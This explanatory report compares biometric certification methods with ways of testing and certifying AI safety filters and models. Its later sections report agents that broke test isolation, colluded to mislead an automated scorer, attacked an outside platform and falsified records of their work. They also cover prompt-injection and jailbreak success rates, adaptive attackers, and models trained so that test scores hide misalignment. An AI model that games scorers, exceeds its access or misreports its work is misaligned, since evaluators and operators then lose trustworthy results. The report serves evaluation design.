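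Windows encrypts the templates but also stores everything needed to decrypt them. This is hard to avoid in a system that uses only biometrics. A PIN is the same every time, so a computer can derive a key from it instead of storing one, but two images of one face always differ slightly and don't readily yield the same key. According to Insinuator, moving the key to a security chip wouldn't help much, because the computer must be able to use the key without any secret from the user, so an administrator could too.

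TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello at Black Hat* reported that Microsoft acknowledged the research but stressed the conditions that the attack requires. That is a fair point, since an administrator can already do a great deal of damage on the computer, but the attack also gives the administrator of one computer access to another person's account on the company network. Microsoft already offered a protective option called Enhanced Sign-in Security, but Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* reported that some devices still didn't support it in 2025.

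The researchers don't mention a Common Criteria certificate, so their attack isn't evidence that a certified product failed, but it does show why BIO-iTC requires isolation as well as encryption. If the main operating system can't reach the key or the unencrypted templates, administrator rights on that system are not enough for this attack. However, BIO-iTC's 2026 draft works only with the mobile device profile. BIO-iTC plans to extend the module to the profile for general-purpose operating systems, which would suit more laptops and desktops.

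### Injected video in remote identity checks

A phone's unlock sensor is inside a device that the owner chose and a laboratory may have evaluated. Remote identity checks lack this protection. A bank opening an account online may ask a new customer to photograph an identity document and film their own face. The customer supplies the camera and the computer or phone, so an impostor controls everything in front of the bank's server.

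The impostor can make the device accept a fake camera, or replace the real camera's data before it reaches the bank. ISO/IEC considers this easier on a computer than on a phone, where it may require expertise in mobile apps. The injected data can be an old recording of the victim, an altered video or a fully synthetic face.

Better detection at the sensor may have encouraged injection attacks. Kévin Carta, the proposed leader of the ISO/IEC project on injection, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness detection easily recognises a video on a screen. Attackers therefore have a reason to skip the camera. An injected deepfake has no screen edge or reflection, and an impostor who generates one live can respond to instructions such as "turn your head".

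ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal for a standard cites cases from the news and research as evidence that injection attacks are a real threat, but gives no count of them. Agencies in France, Germany and Spain and the EU's ENISA had also identified such attacks as feasible. This is good evidence that injection is a recognised problem, but it doesn't show how fast the problem has grown.

#### Defences

The working draft describes two kinds of defence and recommends using both. One targets the method of injection, for example by detecting a fake camera or by having the capture device sign its data cryptographically. The other targets the injected material, for example by looking for blur around the mouth of a synthetic face.

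Random instructions help because an attacker can't know in advance which video they'll need. If a bank only asks users to turn their head left then right, or right then left, two recordings are enough. Preparing recordings for more than a hundred possible sequences takes far more work. The server should choose the sequence, since an attacker could alter a choice made on their own device. Live deepfakes weaken this defence, although ISO/IEC expects them to contain more visible defects than carefully prepared ones.

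### Standards for testing injection

CEN/TS 18099, from 2024, is the first European specification for injection attack tests. The international project, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on it. Experts in biometrics and information security work on the project together because injection attacks involve both fields.

The working draft of April 2025 defines three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Kinds of injected material | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
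|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

A product could therefore conform at the basic level without anyone having tried an injection attack. The upper two levels are more demanding than BIO-iTC's test in one important respect, because the evaluator must include methods and materials not directly listed in the product's security target, so the developer can't prepare for the exact test.

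The draft also has no equivalent of the 15% limit for artefacts. An attack counts as a working exploit once it has succeeded and the evaluator has reproduced it at least once. This suits digital attacks because a file that works is easy to reuse, whereas a handmade fake finger may work only occasionally. Separately, a product can't receive a positive result if it rejects too many genuine users, for instance more than 15%.

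As with fakes, the evaluator rates successful attacks by the effort they take, but the ISO/IEC draft uses different scores and thresholds from BIO-iTC's. An attack worth 10 to 19 points limits a product to AVA_VAN.1 under the draft, but to AVA_VAN.2 under BIO-iTC's 2022 table. Buyers therefore can't compare the two kinds of rating by their points.

The ISO/IEC draft excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, although defences against injection methods are expected to rely on them. An evaluator can report that two or three injection methods failed, but a separate evaluation has to establish whether the keys and signatures are sound. Altered templates are also out of scope, because the draft covers only point 2 of the diagram.

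#### Progress and use

ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the standard as a working draft at stage 20.60, the close of a comment period, which ended in June 2025. The proposal set July 2027 as the latest target date. One testing specialist, quoted in February 2026 in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, expected a mature standard to take almost two more years, which would mean early 2028.

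The testing company iBeta began offering tests of injection attack detection against the European specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The FIDO Alliance has added requirements for injection detection to its own certification.

According to the ISO/IEC draft, the European specification is meant to fit EU regulations. AFNOR, the French standards body that proposed the international project, named digital identity wallets among the systems under threat and suggested that certification schemes could adopt the standard. A wallet provider would need such a test as well as one with artefacts, because passing either is little evidence that the product would pass the other.

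## Which parts of the method can be used for AI models

The AI components most like an attack detector are narrow classifiers with a yes-or-no output. One example is the filter that a chatbot's operator uses to block dangerous requests before they reach the language model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. Like a fake-finger detector, such a filter computes a score and compares it with a threshold, and it misses some attacks and blocks some innocent messages. An evaluator can count both kinds of error without knowing how the weights produce the score. The same is true of a weapon detector for surveillance video. General-purpose models resemble attack detectors much less, because they have no single yes-or-no output.

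### A requirement for a chatbot filter

BIO-iTC's module has a limit with a stated confidence for strangers, and a separate limit for each kind of artefact without a stated confidence. A filter needs both features in the same requirement, because nearly everyone it has to stop is trying to get past it. Suppose an operator wants to certify a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons. In the biometric form, the requirement could be:

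> The filter shall block requests for help making weapons. Its miss rate shall not exceed 1% for each attack class in version 1 of the attack set, and its false alarm rate shall not exceed 0.1% for ordinary messages. Both limits apply to the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

The security target would add the conditions: the exact weights and threshold, the languages covered, the maximum length of a message, and how many blocked messages an account can send before the operator suspends it. An attack class corresponds to an artefact species and contains prompts made by the same method, such as translating the request or presenting it as fiction.

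The module has other details worth copying. BIO-iTC lets developers repeat the recognition requirement for each biometric characteristic, with different error rates. A filter's developer could do the same for text, images and speech. BIO-iTC also suggests that the product log detected attacks and that an administrator control the detection settings. An evaluator can check a filter for both features by conventional means.

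#### How many prompts the test needs

If the filter misses nothing, the number of prompts *n* in each class has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such number is 299, and the rule of three gives 300. Ten classes therefore need about 3,000 prompts, which is far easier than comparing 174 people with one another or making dozens of artificial fingers.

However, a test that allows no misses would fail most good filters. The table shows what happens to a filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every class, a tenth of the limit:

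| Misses allowed per class | Prompts per class | Chance of passing one class | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 42% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 92% |

All three tests protect equally well against a bad filter, because a filter that misses exactly 1% of a class has about a 5% chance of passing that class in any of them. The test with 7,730 prompts is less likely to fail a good filter. Running that many prompts is still inexpensive for software, so there is little reason to use the smallest test.

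To test for false alarms, the evaluator could send 10,000 ordinary messages and allow the filter to block up to four. This overall limit has the same weakness as the limit on false non-matches. If nurses write 1% of the ordinary messages and the filter blocks 5% of theirs, that adds only 0.05 percentage points to the false alarm rate, so the filter can pass while being a nuisance to nurses.

#### What the numbers assume

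The calculation treats the prompts as independent. If the evaluator writes ten prompts and makes 30 small variations of each, the filter may catch or miss all 30 together. If it does, the test has closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 26% instead of 1%. Repeating the same prompt is even less useful because a filter normally gives the same text the same score, while a finger leaves a slightly different image each time.

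The prompts also have to represent their class, and the class must be narrow. Suppose a class called "other languages" covers 30 languages equally, and the filter misses 20% of requests in one of them and none in the rest. Its miss rate for the class is 0.67%, so it meets the limit, although anyone who speaks that language can get a request through one time in five.

To test a filter, someone has to decide which prompts are attacks. An evaluator knows that a fake finger is an attack because they made it, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a question on the history of explosives is one. A few wrong labels matter when the limit on missed attacks is 1%. If three of 299 prompts labelled as attacks are actually harmless and the filter correctly lets them through, it fails a test that allows no misses.

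None of the prompts used to test the filter should have been in its training data. BIO-iTC doesn't require developers to disclose this kind of overlap for faces and fingers, but a requirement for filters should make them disclose it for prompts.

Finally, the miss rate applies to a single try. If tries are independent, an attacker facing a filter with a 1% miss rate has about a 10% chance of getting past it at least once in ten tries, and a 63% chance in 100. The limit on blocked messages therefore matters as much for the filter as the attempt limit does for a phone, and an attacker can weaken it by using several accounts.

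#### The filter or the whole chatbot

The requirement above covers only the filter, just as the APCER covers only a fake-finger detector. An operator could instead claim a rate for the whole chatbot, similar to the IAPAR, which covers a whole recognition system. An attack would then count as successful only if it got past the filter, the model answered it, and any output filter let the answer through.

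The rate for the whole chatbot is closer to what the public cares about, but it can make a poor filter look good. If the filter misses 90% of attacks and the model refuses 99% of those, only 0.9% of attacks succeed. If the operator later replaces the model with one that refuses less, the old result no longer holds, even though the filter hasn't changed. A company that sells a filter for use with other companies' models should therefore claim the filter's own rate. The operator of a complete chatbot should probably claim both.

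### A shared set of attacks

A toolbox like BIO-iTC's is easier to make for software than for fingerprint recognition. Laboratories can all send identical prompts, while fake fingers can dry out and their quality depends on the maker's skill with silicone. Versions are also simple to track. BIO-iTC requires a security target to include the exact version and date of each toolbox and a link to it, and the same rule could apply to an attack set for filters.

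But it is also easier for a developer to train on the exact items in a digital set. A phone's developer can train on the kinds of fake in the toolbox but not on the exact objects used in the test, because each evaluator makes new ones. If BIO-iTC's counterpart for filters published the prompts themselves, a developer could train the filter on all of them.

*JAI-Trust* (2026), a slide deck from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) on a project to build benchmarks for generative AI, also warns that developers could train on the test items if the details became public. The planned platform is required to hide the test data and scoring criteria even from the people running an evaluation. They also wouldn't receive results for individual answers.

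This protects well against tuning, but it makes a verdict hard to challenge. A developer whose filter failed couldn't check whether the prompts had the right labels. One compromise, suggested by the biometric arrangement, is to publish a description of each attack class with some examples, and have the laboratory write new prompts for each evaluation. After the verdict, the developer could see the prompts its filter missed, and the laboratory would never use them again. Results would be somewhat less comparable, since one laboratory could write harder prompts than another from the same description.

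Secrecy also depends on where the test runs. Japan AISI wants its platform to handle models available only through a provider's online interface, but the provider would then receive every test prompt and could keep it. FIDO's rule giving the laboratory exclusive access would be safer where the developer can hand over a copy of the filter.

A technical community would have to write the set and keep it current. It could start from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes in nine countries and the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that the network's members met in Seoul this year to discuss the science of AI evaluation (UK AISI, 2026). BIO-iTC also includes developers and testing laboratories, and a filter community would need their cooperation too.

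### The evaluator's own search

After the fixed test, a biometric evaluator has a week to improve on the known fakes. This step also works well for filters. An evaluator could start with the prompts the filter missed, or those it barely caught if it shows its scores, and then vary their wording, language or format.

The evaluator must retest any apparent weakness on new prompts, because a long search turns up some by chance. Suppose the evaluator tries 200 variations, with 20 prompts for each, on a filter whose true miss rate is 1% for every variation. About three variations will show two or more misses, an apparent miss rate of at least 10%. A fresh sample of several hundred prompts would show that their miss rate is also about 1%.

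An evaluator who finds a significantly different fake must wait for BIO-iTC to approve it and publish it in the toolbox. This rule would be a mistake for AI models, because prompts spread as fast as people can copy them. An attack found by the evaluator should count against the filter at once if it is within the required effort level. The ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks is a better example to follow, because it requires evaluators to include attacks that the product's security target doesn't list.

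### Rating attacks by effort

The most advanced proposal for AI under the Common Criteria is a planned standard, ISO/IEC 25959, which would adapt the method's points table for attack potential to deep learning. The British Standards Institution's website lists the proposal as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

A laboratory has to search public sources for possible weaknesses. For 2022 to 2024, the proposers counted about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title and another 613 with "poisoning attacks", compared with 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. No laboratory can work through that many papers in an evaluation that should take a few months.

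The solution in the proposal is to discard papers whose attacks take more effort than the product has to resist. The general Common Criteria table is too vague for this, so the new one would use terms from the research literature, such as the attacker's knowledge of the model, the computing time and the number of queries. It would also match the table's four levels to the three in EU law. The proposers give an example for each:

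- For low-risk personal use, the laboratory would consider attackers who know little about the product or about deep learning, and would ignore attacks that involve training a model.
- For an automated shop till, it would concentrate on physical attacks shown to work in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one.
- For a self-driving car, it would assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and defences.

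The last example is stricter than BIO-iTC's approach, which does not require design documents even at PAD-L3. It is also more useful for a learned component, because an evaluator who knows which defence a product uses can look for attacks that beat similar defences.

A weakness of the first example is that an expert may have to train a model to create an attack, but anyone can use the attack once it is published. The biometric table handles this better by scoring finding an attack and carrying it out separately. The proposal is based on smart-card tables, and smart-card evaluators also score the two separately, so the final standard may do so too.

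Suppose an expert works for a month, using public information and ordinary equipment, and finds a prompt that reliably passes a chatbot's filter. Under BIO-iTC's scores, as set out by Common Criteria in 2022, the search gets 4 points for time and 4 for expertise. Pasting the prompt takes a layman a moment and adds no points, so the total is 8 and the attack is rated Basic. The same search on a phone would score at least 12, because access to somebody's phone adds 4 points. A filter at the lowest level would have to resist attacks that an expert needs a month to find. That is demanding but reasonable, since one prompt may work for everybody who copies it.

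These scores would need recalibrating for filters. As with phones, a week is enough to find only some of the attacks in this class, and automated attackers make time harder to score.

The standard is far from finished. A comment period on the working draft closed on 25 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. ISO describes the scope as image recognition, though others may use the table where they wish. In the abstract for a talk at this year's International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), one of the standard's eight editors goes further and promises attention to language models and AI agents. The editor mentions a trial of the ratings on an example product only as a possible future project, so nobody yet knows whether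 two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

A shared attack set would also reduce the amount of reading that prompted the project. BIO-iTC's members read the papers together and turn the relevant attacks into toolbox items, so each laboratory only has to look for newer attacks. If laboratories had a rating table but no toolbox, each would have to sort the same 2,750 papers.

### Stricter evaluation of one component

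BIO-iTC's draft lets a phone maker claim a higher assurance level for face recognition than for the rest of the phone. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to evaluate its filter thoroughly and everything else more lightly. This makes certification affordable, but the certificate must not imply that the laboratory evaluated the whole chatbot to the higher level.

The evaluator would also have to check that every message goes through the filter. A certified filter gives no protection on a path that skips it, such as one for uploaded files, just as a fingerprint reader's detector gives no protection if the software never calls it. This check is ordinary software evaluation, and the design documents and source code are good evidence for it.

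A more radical option is to leave the learned component out of the security functions. Seth Nielson of Crimson Vista proposes this in *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (ICCC, 2026) as a way to certify products with language models at EAL2 today. The language model runs in an isolated part of the product, and conventional "mediator" software controls what passes in and out. The evaluator examines the mediators and doesn't have to trust the model.

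Fixed rules work for limiting a model's actions when a rule can describe them. If a mediator blocks the model from deleting a file without a password, the evaluator can verify that rule in the mediator's code, and it holds whatever the model produces. Rules work less well for content, because no short list of them separates a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one. Separating them takes a learned filter, which would itself be a security function whose error rates would have to be measured.

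Nielson's long-term proposal covers such cases with optional packages of requirements for "guardrails" on uncertain outputs. The abstract presents Common Criteria as rooted in determinism, where the same input always gives a predictable output, and concludes that traditional evaluation is difficult or impossible for language models. Biometric certification is a counterexample to the claim about determinism, since BIO-iTC limits how often the phone may be wrong instead of requiring a predictable answer. The abstract doesn't mention biometrics, but FIA_MBV_EXT.1 is an existing example of the kind of requirement such a package would need.

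### Confidential evidence and embedded assessors

Filter developers have good reason to keep the details private, since a list of the filter's misses would help attackers. The arrangement used in biometric certification would suit them, where an independent evaluator reads the confidential performance report and the public sees only the claims and the verdict.

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside assessors to work inside the companies. People who work inside a company can notice problems that no test plan anticipated. In this respect the arrangements can go further than biometric certification, in which a BIO-iTC evaluator shouldn't even ask for the detector's detailed design.

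These arrangements lack a common requirement and a pass mark. A phone either meets the 15% limit or fails, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. An embedded assessor can report that a company's filter is weak, but there is no agreed threshold for failing it, and assessors at two companies may examine different things.

The two approaches could be combined for a filter. An assessor already inside the company could run a shared attack set on the exact version in use and publish the result for each class against a common limit. The company could not withhold the verdict, but it could still keep the filter's design and the prompts it missed secret.

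### Other proposals under the Common Criteria

Interest in AI within the Common Criteria community has grown quickly. The October 2025 conference agenda, ICCC (2025), has one session on AI with three talks. One, by Naruki Kai of IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, was about rethinking assurance. Another presented a Malaysian government platform for evaluating, auditing and testing AI. The third, judging by its title, was about using AI to help certify other products. The 2026 agenda, ICCC (2026), has several sessions on AI and lists Kai as a project editor of ISO/IEC 25959. Many of the talks are again about AI as a tool for laboratories and developers, so the number of AI talks exaggerates the amount of work on certifying AI itself.

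France has the broadest official effort. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set up a working group in 2025 with licensed laboratories and other French organisations. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has produced general methods based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and now wants international approval for them. The methods aren't specific to any use or evaluation level, but experience with biometrics suggests that they will need a supplement for each use. BIO-iTC could set numerical limits because it had narrowed the purpose to unlocking a phone.

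CLR Labs, a French testing company, has written a modular protection profile for any system based on machine learning. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this profile with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model. The profile instead uses conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to protect AI-specific assets, which are taken from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. Such an evaluation could show, for example, that an outsider can't replace a filter's weights, but it would not by itself show how many attacks the filter misses with the correct weights. A filter needs both kinds of evidence, just as a phone needs both an isolated processing area and a test with fakes.

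Italy's agency, ACN, has so far offered only a general position. Its 2026 ICCC talk, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argues that certification should evolve with AI rather than be replaced, but the abstract contains no specific method.

In a report written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, ENISA instead examined how far existing general standards can be applied to AI, including ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security and ISO 9001 for managing quality. Both standards concern how an organisation works, and neither limits a model's errors, so a developer could follow them and still have a filter that misses a third of attacks.

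These proposals barely mention biometrics. The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal lists face recognition as a use for its table, but it cites smart cards, not biometric evaluation, as the precedent for adapting the table. The conference abstracts on the French, Italian, CLR Labs and Crimson Vista proposals don't mention biometrics, and none of them reports a completed evaluation of an AI model.

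## Where AI models break the method

Biometric certification depends on conditions that phones and fingerprint readers mostly meet. The phone limits the number of tries, and testers can estimate from a sample of strangers how often others will get in. Every comparison has a right answer, and making a fake face or fingerprint takes work. The product stays the same while the laboratory tests it and can't interfere with the test. A narrow AI filter meets several of these conditions, but the general-purpose models that chatbots and AI agents use for almost any task meet few.

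### How many tries an attacker gets

A low error rate protects a phone only because the phone also limits failed tries. The FIDO Alliance set a limit of five attempts in a 2017 draft of its rules, and NIST requires login services to limit failed attempts on each account. If the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tries are independent, a stranger who gets five has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

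An attacker who makes a million tries against software with the same error rate can expect 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 successes. To bring the risk over a million tries back to 0.05%, the developer would need an error rate of 1 in 2 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 6 billion error-free trials.

Real attackers do gain from repetition, though less than this formula predicts. The best figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an Anthropic model from November 2025, and VentureBeat reports them for its successor, Opus 4.6. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one shared test. The table compares the measured success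 rates with those that independent tries would produce:

| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Success if tries were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are lower because successes cluster in situations that a model handles badly, much as false matches cluster on certain people. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of its tries against Opus 5 succeeded. If every try had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did, but that is still about a third of the scenarios, despite the low success rate per try.

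A requirement for a model therefore has to specify the number of tries, as BIO-iTC does by distinguishing attempts from transactions. Repeating the same request counts as a new try, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random and may answer a request it refused a minute earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests this by sending each of 50 requests repeatedly in its original wording, at an ordinary randomness setting. The paper also varies how many answers an attack may collect, since an attack that gets five answers has more chances than one that gets one.

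#### What rate limits can restore

A limit on failed attempts restores the condition if every attempt requires an account and accounts are hard to get. Suppose a filter misses 1 attack in 10,000 and the operator closes an account after five blocked messages. An attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once, and so about 2,000 accounts. An attacker could automate opening that many if each required only an email address, but few attackers could do it if each required a verified identity document.

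A limit on the number of tries does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the copy sets the limit. Limits also do little against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page for AI agents to read. The attacker needs no account, since each try comes from the account of a victim whose agent reads the page. If 100,000 agents read the page and the instruction works 0.2% of the time, the attacker compromises about 200 of them without exceeding any limit.

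Attackers can also practise on one AI model before attacking another. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test had learned on earlier models before it tried Opus 5. A thief can practise on an identical phone, but still needs a copy of the owner's finger to unlock the stolen one.

Anthropic points out that its tests favor the attacker, because real attackers seldom know how the target is set up and risk detection with every extra try. Monitoring for attacks partly makes up for the lack of a lockout, but an evaluator can put a number of tries in the formula only if the operator commits to cutting off an attacker after a stated number.

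### Attackers choose their prompts

The upper bound *U*(*k*, *n*) predicts future errors only if future attempts come from the same population as those in the test. Attempts by zero-effort impostors roughly meet this condition, but attempts by people who write prompts may not, because they can keep the prompts that work and drop the rest.

In a public challenge, people sent 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded, as Willison (2026) reported on his blog. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with written instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands from an email. If the emails had been a random sample of future attacks, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05% per email with 95% confidence. But the emails contained only the methods that the participants thought of, and future attackers may use others. The result is decent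 evidence that casual attackers would fail against such an assistant, and much weaker evidence about skilled ones.

A test result with no successful attacks can also become outdated quickly. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. In Anthropic's coding test five months later, in July, 17% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 when it ran without extended reasoning, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The tests used different models and probably different scenarios, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A better attacker is a likely cause, because the one in the July test had learned on the same 40 scenarios, possibly with Opus 4.8 among the models it practised on.

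Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it uses attackers that adapt to the model's responses. This partly addresses the problem, because the developer can then claim, for example, that a stated type of attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeds in at most a tenth of scenarios. Such a claim is more like an attack potential rating than a false match rate, and it becomes outdated when somebody builds a better attacker.

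Biometric testers face the same difficulty with fake faces and fingerprints, but making one takes effort and the phone allows few tries. Both protections are also weaker for AI models.

### Judging whether an answer is harmful

When a matcher compares two samples, testers know the right answer because they recorded who supplied each one. A question about how malware works could come from a student, a defender or a criminal, and the right answer may be different for each. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for fields where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. The same answer may therefore be an error in one form and correct in the other.

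The answers also have to be judged, and when there are thousands of them, the judge is often another AI model. The judge's errors limit what the test can show, just as a fingerprint test would be limited if the laboratory sometimes mixed up whose finger it was testing. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge catches every success but also marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful. The measured success rate is 0.5% + 99.5% × 2%, or about 2.5%. The model would fail a 1% limit that it actually meets, however many prompts the laboratory used. With a judge that is too lenient, a model can pass a limit that it actually exceeds.

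The problem is worse for broad properties than for single answers. In a report on using AI to correct alignment failures (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intends), Anthropic calls one of its main kinds of evaluation only a proxy for real-world misalignment. It adds that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

A test can have a right answer again if the claim is narrowed to what the model does instead of the content it produces. For example, ordinary software can check the claim that "the agent doesn't send a private file to an outside address because of an instruction in a web page". In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether each injected instruction had its intended effect. This approach works for data theft, unauthorised payments and deleted files.

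To make verdicts on a model's answers more consistent, the developer can publish a detailed content policy, have several people judge each disputed answer, and report how often the judges disagree. Two laboratories with different policies would still count different answers as errors. Checking users' identities also helps. If an operator gives only approved security companies access to a less restricted version of a model, an evaluator can test the access control with conventional methods. Someone still has to decide which companies to approve and what the model may tell them.

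### The cost of another attack

Physical tests are slow. When iBeta (2024) tested a face authentication app from Topaz, the plan was to make 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations for each artefact species, or as many as fitted into eight hours. To finish all 200 in that time, the tester had to make one every 2.4 minutes on average. iBeta made 900 attacks in total. In a later test of an app from Regula, iBeta (2025) made 750 attacks using five species. No attack succeeded in either test.

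A million presentations at 2.4 minutes each would take one person about 20 working years. This labour limits attackers as well as testers, because a criminal who wants to try many variations of a mask has to make and present each one. By contrast, Anthropic's automated attacker made 8,000 tries against each configuration of each model in the coding test, and a larger computing budget would have allowed more.

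Text attacks are also easy to copy, while a fake finger works against only one person. Anthropic notes that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. The organisers of the test that Anthropic shared with other developers picked 1,130 attacks, largely because they worked on several models.

Automation also makes it harder to list every class of attack. BIO-iTC can maintain a toolbox because there are a limited number of ways to make something that a particular sensor will read as skin. Prompts can vary in language, format, topic and length, and an attacker can combine these variations automatically. A laboratory can define classes, as it would for a filter, but it has less reason to think that they cover the possible attacks.

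Unlike phone makers, operators of hosted models can block a known attack for all their users at once. This helps against exact copies of the attack but only partly solves the problem, because an attacker can reword the prompt with almost no effort. Each block also changes the product that the laboratory evaluated.

### Training on cases like the test

Just as fake detectors tend to do worse on unfamiliar fakes, general-purpose models can do well on a familiar test and worse elsewhere. Anthropic found this with a test of conduct rather than of attacks. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option, then trained versions of it on different data:

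| Training data | Rate of unethical action |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, with acceptable behaviour | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the model explaining its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |

(The quantities were about 30 million tokens, or word fragments, for the smaller sets and 85 million for the largest.)

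The last version looks excellent on this test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such cases didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits of other situations. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Sonnet 4.5, a released Anthropic model trained on similar cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

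Another dataset did just as well on the test with only 3 million tokens. It contained conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Two models can therefore get the same score on the main test but behave differently elsewhere. A certificate based on that score would not distinguish between them unless it also took into account how the developer had trained them.

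Kutasov and colleagues accept this kind of training for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training), where they consider it sensible to train on the exact cases that matter. This suits a narrow filter better than a general-purpose model, whose test cases represent a tiny share of the situations in which it will be used.

Developers can also train on the test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this happening with chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It warns that training can influence properties a developer meant to use only for checking, and that evaluations may then badly mislead the developer.

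The obvious remedy is to keep training and testing strictly separate. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests for Opus 5 use different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from its training, and that it did not train the model on the 129 browser test environments. An outside laboratory with a secret test set could ensure this separation without relying on the developer's word. That would restore the condition for the first evaluation, but each further evaluation would weaken it a little, because a developer that submits several versions can keep whichever scores best, even without seeing a test case.

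### Agents that probe the evaluation

A fingerprint detector only turns an image into a score, so it can't find out how the laboratory counts errors or change the count. AI agents can do both if the test gives them access to a computer that the evaluators haven't isolated well enough.

The clearest evidence comes from hacking tasks that OpenAI gave its agents in July 2026. Three researchers investigated at the company for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to mislead the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to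 steal answers.

METR found that some agents also falsified records of their own work, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and always on a small scale. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall account.

This could make the error count used in certification wrong. The formula for passing assumes that the count of *k* errors in *n* trials is correct, and a larger test doesn't help if the tested item can alter the record of what it did. In its system card for the September models, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason for greater uncertainty.

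These agents were pursuing a high score on a hacking test, so the incident doesn't show that models behave more safely under test than in ordinary use. But it makes that possibility harder to dismiss, because an agent that reasons about how it will be scored could change its behaviour to suit the scorer. In a June progress report, METR (2026) already listed unwanted reasoning of this sort among the kinds of deceptive behaviour it tracks.

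Conventional security can restore part of the condition. Evaluators can keep the scorer and the logs on computers that the agent can't reach, block communication between agents, and remove impossible tasks. Common Criteria laboratories could check their own test equipment the way they check isolation in products. These measures protect the record but don't stop a model from recognising a test. More realistic tests and monitoring in ordinary use only reduce that problem, because nobody can be sure that a model can't tell a test from ordinary use. Testing a filter instead of the whole model avoids the problem almost entirely, because a filter can't take actions.

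### Models change faster than evaluations finish

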